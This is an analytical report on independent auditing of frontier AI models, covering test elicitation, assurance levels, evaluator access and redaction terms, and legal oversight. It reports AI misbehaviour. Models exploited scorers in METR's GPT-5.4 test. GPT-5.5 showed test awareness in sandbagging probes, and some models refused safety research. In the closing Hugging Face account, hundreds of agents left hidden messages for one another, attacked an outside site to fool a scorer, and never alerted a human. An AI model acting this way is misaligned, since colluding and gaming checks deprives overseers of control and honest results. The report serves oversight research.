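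Secrecy can also protect the auditor. A developer that sees the auditor's questions can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores too high or too reassuring. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind let AVERI, the auditing research institute that Brundage leads, run tests without Google seeing the prompts.

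To check the bioweapon claim, an auditor would want the original test plan, the exact prompts, the model's full answers, the scoring rules and the records of who approved the result. It would also want the runs that staff discarded, because readers of the system card could not tell if the developer had run a test five times and reported only the lowest score.

Interviews help the auditor learn which records to request. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Employees can only do this if they feel free to talk. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in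 AI safety push*.

METR has tried some of these methods on several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chains of thought", the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. The developers also supplied non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed companies rather than models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of being timed to product releases.

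### Checking the developer's tests

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) has the most detailed advice on what can go wrong in a test. The auditor has to know which version of a model the staff tested, because developers keep adjusting their models. A biology score from an earlier version, or from one with different safeguards, may not hold for the version that customers get.

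Test results also depend on the software around the model, which OpenAI calls the "harness". It consists of the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that let a model work through a long task. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated computer networks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. An auditor who tested the same model without that feature would have underestimated its abilities.

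Scores also depend on the computing budget. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound and consider the expected cost of each success alongside the success rate. If each attempt costs $10 and one in twenty works, a success costs $200 on average, which many attackers could afford.

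A small test gives only a rough estimate of a model's ability, even if the setup is good. A model that solves 10 of 20 tasks scores 50%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 72%. Models can also give different answers to the same question, so the auditor needs to know how many times staff ran each task and whether they reported the average, best or worst attempt.

Errors in the tasks or the grading can also distort results. A wrong answer key, or a missing file that makes a task impossible, can make a capable model look weak. A model can also look too strong because it saw the questions in training or exploited a flaw in the scoring to get credit without doing the work. METR found many such exploits in a test of GPT-5.4. At first the model seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR discounted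 the successes that came from exploits. The auditor therefore has to read a sample of the transcripts, including those of successful attempts.

An audit needs to treat refusals separately from wrong answers. If a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, a grader may record a failure even if the model could have answered correctly. Scoring refusals this way is acceptable when testing safeguards, but it is misleading when the test is meant to measure ability.

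A model's awareness that it is being evaluated is harder to correct for. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it understood that a high score might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its behaviour was being tested in 52% of these samples, compared with none in the comparison condition. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, so this result is weaker evidence of how GPT-5.5 would behave elsewhere.

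Finally, the auditor checks whether the result supports the claim. OpenAI separates claims about what a model can do, claims about how well safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. A comparison needs the same harness for every model, while a claim about ability needs the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably build. A fair ranking can therefore still understate what all the models can do. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of staged hacking competitions, which may measure skill at puzzles rather than at real attacks.

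### How weak elicitation produces a passing score

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least half of 200 laboratory-planning tasks written by biologists. With good tools, a generous budget and no refusals, the model can solve 120 of them, or 60%, which is above the threshold.

The developer's staff test it through a plain chat window with a small budget, and count refusals as failures. Of the 120 tasks within its ability, the model refuses 30, runs out of budget on 24 and fails 12 for lack of a software tool. It solves the other 54 and scores 27%. The auditor then repairs the setup one fault at a time:

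| Setup | Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval | Result against the 50% line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's original test | 54 of 200 | 27% | 21–33% | Passes as safe |
| Refusals removed | 84 of 200 | 42% | 35–49% | Passes as safe |
| Larger budget as well | 108 of 200 | 54% | 47–61% | Over the line, but uncertain |
| Software tool as well | 120 of 200 | 60% | 53–67% | Clearly over the line |

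The interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. It accounts only for chance variation in which tasks the biologists wrote, not for the weakness of the whole setup. If the developer had used 2,000 similar tasks, its interval would have narrowed to 25–29%, but the estimate would still have been wrong because the setup was too weak.

The second row shows that an auditor who discovered the refusals, corrected for them and stopped there would have found a real flaw in the developer's test and still endorsed a false claim. Auditors have no rule for when to stop looking, but a score that keeps rising as the setup improves is a sign to continue. Once the score levels off, there is some reassurance, though a better tool might raise it again.

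An auditor can go too far in trying to raise the model's score. If the auditor gave the model a budget and custom software that no novice could obtain, a high score would not contradict a claim about novices. How far the auditor should go therefore also depends on the definition of a novice agreed at the start of the audit.

### Rerunning and extending the tests

Rerunning every test takes a lot of time and computing power. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors may do so where the risks are high and resources permit, but more often they rerun only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Selective reruns are a sensible way to catch coding errors. They would have missed the weak setup in the invented example, because 27% is neither surprising nor close to 50%, and a faithful rerun would have repeated the same setup.

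The auditor therefore also needs its own tests, or at least modified versions of the developer's. Newer auditors may not be able to write their own. A July 2026 guide from a network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) covers how to run existing automated tests. The guide says these will probably be among the first kinds of evaluation that new third parties run.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a review of test methods is most useful early, while the developer can still change the design. This advice conflicts with auditor independence, because an auditor that suggested better biology questions would later be judging some of its own work, which AB 1405 forbids. A developer could avoid the problem by hiring one organization to advise and another to audit, if it can find two with the expertise.

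### Weighing the evidence and writing the conclusion

The auditor's score may be higher than the developer's, and the interview notes and records may agree only in part. Averaging the two scores would make little sense if one came from a broken setup. The auditor has to explain the difference, and if it can't, the report should give both scores and describe the claim as unconfirmed.

Brundage and colleagues want the developer to have a structured chance to correct factual errors before the report is final, without undue influence on its conclusions. Corrections can be hard to distinguish from undue influence. A developer could get the same finding removed by pointing out that the auditor tested the wrong version, which is a factual correction, or by arguing that the auditor's budget was unrealistic, which is a dispute about judgment.

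In one proposed design, the audit report would follow a standard structure covering the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning, and recommendations. Company boards and some regulators would get the full text, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Auditors should state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion should lapse when those conditions are no longer met, because a change to the model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger a new review.

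On the bioweapon claim, an auditor might honestly conclude that it found no material help for novices in one named version of the model, with safeguards on and up to a stated budget, and that it did not test modified copies. This is much weaker than concluding that "the model is safe", but even this may stretch the evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). In the same report, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex, because each added component is another source of variation.

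### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can follow all these steps and still deserve different amounts of trust if one auditor saw the company's internal records and the other saw only what the company sent. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. The levels run from time-limited audits of a particular system at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4. They grade how much confidence an audit can support, regardless of whether its findings are good or bad.

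| Level | What the auditor works from | What it could establish | What it could not rule out | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides | Properties of a particular system | Misleading or missing information; problems elsewhere in the company | Baseline for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on company statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A determined effort to deceive the auditor | Near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art |
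| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions taken for granted | Company-wide conclusions that depend little on trust | Some material deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that holds up even if the company is trying to deceive | The absence of materially significant deception | Honest mistakes that the company and the auditor share | Not yet feasible |

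The entries on what an audit could not rule out depend on how much the auditor still takes on trust. In the invented example, an AAL-1 auditor with access to the model could find the weak elicitation by running better tests, but would have to accept the developer's word that this was the model customers would get. An AAL-2 auditor could check that statement against internal records, though a company might still fool the auditor by falsifying them. Only AAL-4 would rule out a swapped model or a hidden set of failing results.

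No level guarantees that the auditor asks the right biology questions. Even an auditor with complete access and honest hosts could misjudge which laboratory step stops a novice. Nobody has measured how much the error rate falls from one level to the next.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in current practice. The embedded assessments that began later that year give some evaluators more access than AAL-1 does, and may amount to partial versions of AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need techniques and organizations that did not yet exist. Their paper recommends funding research to make these upper levels practical and affordable, and running early pilots at the leading companies, first of AAL-3 and later of AAL-4.

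### Evaluators' and developers' terms compared

By September 2026 several heads of AI companies had called for embedding outside evaluators. In response, AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Brundage. The signatories ask for evaluators who are independent of the company, several evaluation organizations with differing viewpoints, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees.

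Some signatories run evaluation organizations that would gain work and influence if companies agreed, though academics who run no such organization also signed. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry and their reliance on donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. These interests and ties are a reason for evaluators to publish their evidence, but they don't make the conditions wrong.

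OpenAI and the letter's signatories agree on much of the technical work. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim, the system tested, the budget and the checks for misleading results. The letter's call for open methods would cover all of these too. Both sides want competent, independent evaluators and expect a company to use more than one. But OpenAI plans to divide the work by expertise, while the signatories also want evaluators to be free to disagree publicly. If each evaluator has its own part of the safety case, two evaluators might never examine the same claim.

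The signatories want evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to have candid one-to-one conversations with staff. They make exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. METR made a similar proposal in October, requesting access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

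According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, OpenAI's principles instead call for access in proportion to an agreed question, within legal, security and intellectual-property limits. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report likewise lets developers decide when bringing in assessors would be most useful, and at what depth. Developers have reason to be cautious, because an outsider with an employee's access could leak a trade secret or have credentials stolen. The Forum also notes that some test methods reveal sensitive techniques. But narrow access relies on the developer already knowing where its problems are. For example, an auditor with access only to the biology test would not discover that staff had removed a safeguard after the test finished.

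Developers take different positions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators need deep access and says it wants to close the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own. It lists expertise and independence among the requirements for evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the others as sufficient access, including to how the company trained its models, and freedom to publish observations without prior restrictions. Anthropic still withholds the architecture of its models.

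The signatories also want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be able to speak to the company's board without going through management. A company could request only temporary redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's principles also let developers request redactions of sensitive and confidential information. The two sides differ less on whether to allow redactions than on who makes the final decision and how long redactions last.

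Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. The concern is hard to dismiss, because the same information can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. For the bioweapon claim, a description of the training data might show how the model became good at biology and also how a competitor could copy it. If the developer has the final say over what is published, it can remove the evidence and keep the reassuring conclusion.

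OpenAI also wants developers to have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. The case for this is strongest when evaluators find a way around a safeguard, since publishing it would alert attackers to a weakness that still works. Security researchers commonly give software companies time to make repairs for the same reason. The letter has no separate period for repairs, although a company could seek a temporary redaction on grounds of security or public safety. METR asked in October for timely publication.

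Delay harms the public because people keep using the model in the meantime, and by the time the report appears the company can describe the problem as already in the past. There is also little reason to wait when the finding is that a safety claim lacks evidence, since attackers can't use that information. A short, fixed deadline for repairing safeguards, with no delay for other findings, would address most of both sides' concerns.

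No developer is required to follow any of these documents. In November, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet. By OpenAI's own account, the assessment it had just agreed on with METR was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

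## How findings are accepted, disputed or withheld

When an outside assessor finds that a safety claim is wrong, the developer usually decides whether to fix the problem, dispute the finding or release the model anyway. Neither California's nor Illinois's audit law requires a developer to stop a release because an auditor objects. Until the Illinois publication rule starts in 2028, the contract between the developer and the assessor mostly determines what the public hears.

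In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes him as saying they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems, and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

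The negotiations that followed were harder. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control. Measures under discussion to prevent leaks to rivals included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not match all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

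### OpenAI's four embedded assessments

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire studies how models work internally, and Transluce is a research lab that evaluates models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces many of the announced terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones describe Transluce's work.

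| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and selected staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
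| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and fix undesired behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after the later stages of training | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Evidence could contradict each claim. For example, if Apollo found a model disabling a monitor without any sign of the plan in its written reasoning, that would count against the last claim. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

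METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one reinforcement learning run and agreed limits on access and resources. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, so this run is a sensible place to look for a model that learned to cheat. METR could still miss a problem that arose in a different run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment of its monitoring system.

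Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an audit, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is unusual for a client to have tried to buy its assessor.

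METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept model access and tokens from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If OpenAI dislikes a finding, METR loses no fee, but it could lose the access and computing resources it needs for its next assessment.

### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

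Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the "final say on much of what is being investigated". That fairly describes OpenAI's control over what assessors may examine, but Apollo's terms do not give OpenAI a simple veto over Apollo's conclusions.

OpenAI has a lot of control over what Apollo can examine before any findings exist. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. Apollo would therefore presumably need OpenAI's consent to follow a lead into a model outside the agreement. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it could make OpenAI look bad.

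A similar rule applies once Apollo has written its report. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The rule is hard to enforce because it depends on OpenAI's motive. Almost everything about how a frontier model was trained is confidential, so OpenAI could usually give a legitimate reason for removing embarrassing evidence.

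Apollo has some protection against redactions because it can tell readers how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Suppose Apollo concludes that training rewarded a model for hiding errors, and OpenAI removes the training transcripts that show it. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and explain that its main evidence is missing. Readers would know what Apollo had concluded but would have to trust that it was right.

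The terms are stricter for what Apollo learns from talking to employees. Apollo cannot publish this information unless OpenAI provides "formal attestation" (a statement supporting the information) or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

These terms do amount to a veto in one case. If an engineer tells Apollo that staff discarded a bad test result, Apollo finds no record of it, and OpenAI refuses to attest to the claim, Apollo can report the refusal but not the claim. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer can be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to retract. But it works badly when the company has lost or never kept the record, because the engineer's memory may then be the only evidence.

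Publicity is also Apollo's main recourse in a dispute with OpenAI. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo sees its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Speaking publicly could embarrass OpenAI into giving way, but it cannot force the company to produce a document.

### The critics and OpenAI's replies

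Many safety researchers said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Staff often discuss a problem informally long before anyone writes a document about it. An assessor who can't search those discussions has to know which document to request.

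Apollo may have substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can suggest names, but if someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. An employee therefore can't report a problem through Apollo without the company finding out. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessment teams in many cases. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account of these restrictions largely matches Apollo's own.

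According to TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist being shut down, had earlier said that outsiders need broad access to find out whether a developer trained its model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance. Apollo will see the training data relevant to its claims, but OpenAI has a say in what is relevant.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. He still concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

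OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that assessors have a process for getting company statements about what they learn informally. Its spokesperson said the company expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

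These replies don't rebut the main criticism. An ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking permission each time, and being able to request an interview does little for someone who wants to stay anonymous. Ahmad's statement is compatible with the criticism, because access can be deep on one question and still too narrow to reveal a problem elsewhere. Apollo calls the pilot a first step and says that a truly independent assessment would require employee-level access.

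### What Anthropic arranged

Anthropic has come closer to meeting the September pledges, at least with METR. In October it gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. At OpenAI, by contrast, Apollo has to work from an approved list.

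Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Even when an auditor has the right to publish, the developer may redact some of the evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying of its November assessment that Anthropic's redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

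Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could therefore block an unfavourable review of its claims about bioweapons. It said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

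Anthropic justifies its right to approve drafts by saying that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to establish a working relationship. That is a fair reason to check drafts for errors, but a right to comment would be enough. A right of approval also lets the company suppress a correct finding.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's independence requirement bars evaluators from, for example, holding shares in the company or receiving funding from it. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is flattering, because banks cannot choose or dismiss their inspectors, whereas METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

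### How much the terms vary

OpenAI's terms have also changed within a few months. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's public post. METR (2026) disclosed this requirement at the top of the post.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They had much better access than in June but less freedom to publish. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

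| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model through its programming interface, its raw reasoning, and written answers from OpenAI | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Broad summary only, with redactions that the evaluators could not independently disclose |
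| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Material relevant to four agreed claims, and approved staff | Conclusions published; evidence subject to redaction and attestation |
| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | No approval needed; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
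| Anthropic's highest tier (METR) | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | No approval needed; METR can challenge redactions publicly |

An assessor may soften a report even when the contract doesn't require it. METR and Redwood, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack, changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They told Reuters that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said more generally that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

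Assessors can avoid contracts that let a developer block their results by working without its cooperation. METR has evaluated the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models this way. But this only works once a model is public, which is too late to prevent its release, and it reveals little about what happens inside the company.

### Four kinds of audit opinion

Financial auditors state their conclusions in a standard form, which makes an unfavourable one hard to disguise. An unqualified opinion, also called a clean opinion, means that the auditor obtained enough evidence and found the accounts fairly presented in all material respects. If the auditor can't say that, the opinion depends on what went wrong and how far the problem spreads. The International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out the choices:

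| What went wrong | Serious but confined to one part | Serious and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a disclaimer, the auditor withholds an opinion. This differs from a developer withholding a report, because the auditor publicly states that it could not reach a conclusion.

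Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent, but the same categories could apply to the bioweapon claim. An auditor that found the claim well supported would give an unqualified opinion. If the evidence held up except for one laboratory technique that the developer had not tested properly, the auditor would give a qualified opinion. If better tests showed that the model gives novices material help, the opinion would be adverse. If the developer refused to show the original test records and the auditor had no other way to check the claim, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion.

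Some assessors already disclose what was redacted or left unassessed. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the participating companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Apollo will list the questions it could not assess at OpenAI. A standard form for these disclosures would also require assessors to decide whether the gaps are small enough for a qualified opinion or too large for any opinion. Without that requirement, a developer can describe a report full of missing evidence as a completed independent assessment.

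### Boards, regulators and courts

A company's board of directors can overrule the managers who want to release a model. The White House Accord gives boards a reason to take an assessor's findings seriously, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News. A board committee responsible for a company's commitments under the Accord could ask for the full findings and delay the release until the company fixed any problem the assessor found.

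The Accord gives such a committee little guidance. It is one page long, lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures and, according to Reuters, doesn't say how the reviews should work. President Trump called it "morally binding", but directors who accepted the risk would not be breaking a law by departing from it. A committee can also act only on the information it receives, so evaluators have asked to speak to boards without going through management.

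The European Commission can give developers binding orders under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. It can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk when the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate, and fine a developer that refuses. An outside assessor's report could prompt such an evaluation but would not itself stop the model, and an order would cover only the European market.

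In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Independent assessments could matter a great deal in such cases because the company holds most of the evidence about what happened.

Under SB 813, an IVO's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability in a California court. Suppose a model helps someone make a weapon and the victims sue the developer for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. The developer could present a clean audit as evidence that it was careful, and the victims could reply that the auditor used weak tests or never saw important records. An adverse audit would help the victims show that the developer knew about the danger, but the developer could argue that the auditor was wrong or that it had fixed the problem before release.

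This rule suits the current state of the science. Developers would look for the most lenient auditor if a clean audit gave complete protection, and few would volunteer for an audit if an adverse one automatically made them liable. Even under the present rule, a cautious lawyer might advise against a voluntary audit, because the other side in a lawsuit could demand to see an adverse report.

### The path of one adverse finding

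In the invented example, the developer's model scores 27% on the developer's biology test, well below the 50% at which its framework treats a model as dangerous. An auditor fixes the test, and the score rises to 60%. The developer plans to release the model in ten days without extra safeguards and to announce that the model cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The auditor gives an adverse opinion on that claim.

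Suppose first that the only rules are in a private contract like Apollo's. The auditor sends the developer a draft. The developer asks the auditor to remove the biology questions, a reasonable request because they could help an attacker, and argues that the auditor gave the model an unrealistic budget. The auditor can keep its conclusion and publish it with an explanation of what is missing. The release can go ahead unless the contract says otherwise. If the contract were like SecureBio's, the developer could also refuse permission to publish, and the public might never learn about the 60% score.

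Suppose the developer has also signed the White House Accord, and a committee of its board receives the opinion. The directors can order a delay, ask a second auditor to repeat the test, or side with the managers who think the budget was unrealistic. The release still does not have to stop, because the Accord commits the company to an independent evaluation and it has had one.

Suppose the auditor is a designated IVO that the developer hired voluntarily. Under current California law, the developer receives the full report but does not have to publish it, send it to the state, or stop the release because of the adverse opinion. The developer's own framework may be a bigger obstacle. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so if the developer accepts the 60% score and its framework calls for safeguards at scores above 50%, releasing the model without those safeguards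 would break the law. The developer can try to avoid this by rejecting the auditor's score and relying on its own 27%.

A developer that withheld an auditor's adverse opinion would take a risk if it then told the public that the model was safe. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and the adverse opinion would make good faith harder to prove. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but would first have to learn that the opinion existed. A whistleblower might reveal it before the model's release. Otherwise it might come out only in a lawsuit after someone had been harmed.

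Under California's November recommendations, the state would see the full opinion, and the developer would have to prove that it met the state's standards. The adverse opinion would not stop the release by itself, but the state could go to court, where the developer would have to explain why its 27% was more believable than the auditor's 60%. If it failed to persuade the judge, the court could forbid further development of the model until the developer proved that it complied. With ten days to go, the outcome would depend heavily on how quickly the court could hear the case.

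## What completed assessments have found

Outside testing of frontier models goes back at least to GPT-4, which the evaluations team that later became METR tested before OpenAI released it in March 2023, according to OpenAI's system card. Late in 2024 the British and American government institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, according to AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an assessment of GPT-5 in which OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, and METR became more confident that the test results were not misleading. In July 2025 the American institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI first thought that attackers could not use them, but then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's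 *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models, though some often refused to do the work. Most of these exercises tested what a particular model would or could do. In 2026 assessors also began to investigate what had happened inside the companies.

### The Hugging Face investigation

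In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators did not mean to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Together they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening.

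OpenAI then invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR, to investigate. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they agreed to answer. These covered which models were involved, the models' instructions, what the models did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the hacking test itself had contributed.

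OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It had said publicly that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training as early as May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigation covered neither of these matters, nor the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, nor its plans for repairs. The investigators could therefore describe the attack in detail but not establish whether it was part of a wider pattern.

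The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. These agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined in, partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". The investigators found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

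Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they could have cheated immediately. They held back because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts (the records of their actions and reasoning) and disqualify them, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

#### How the evidence changed between visits

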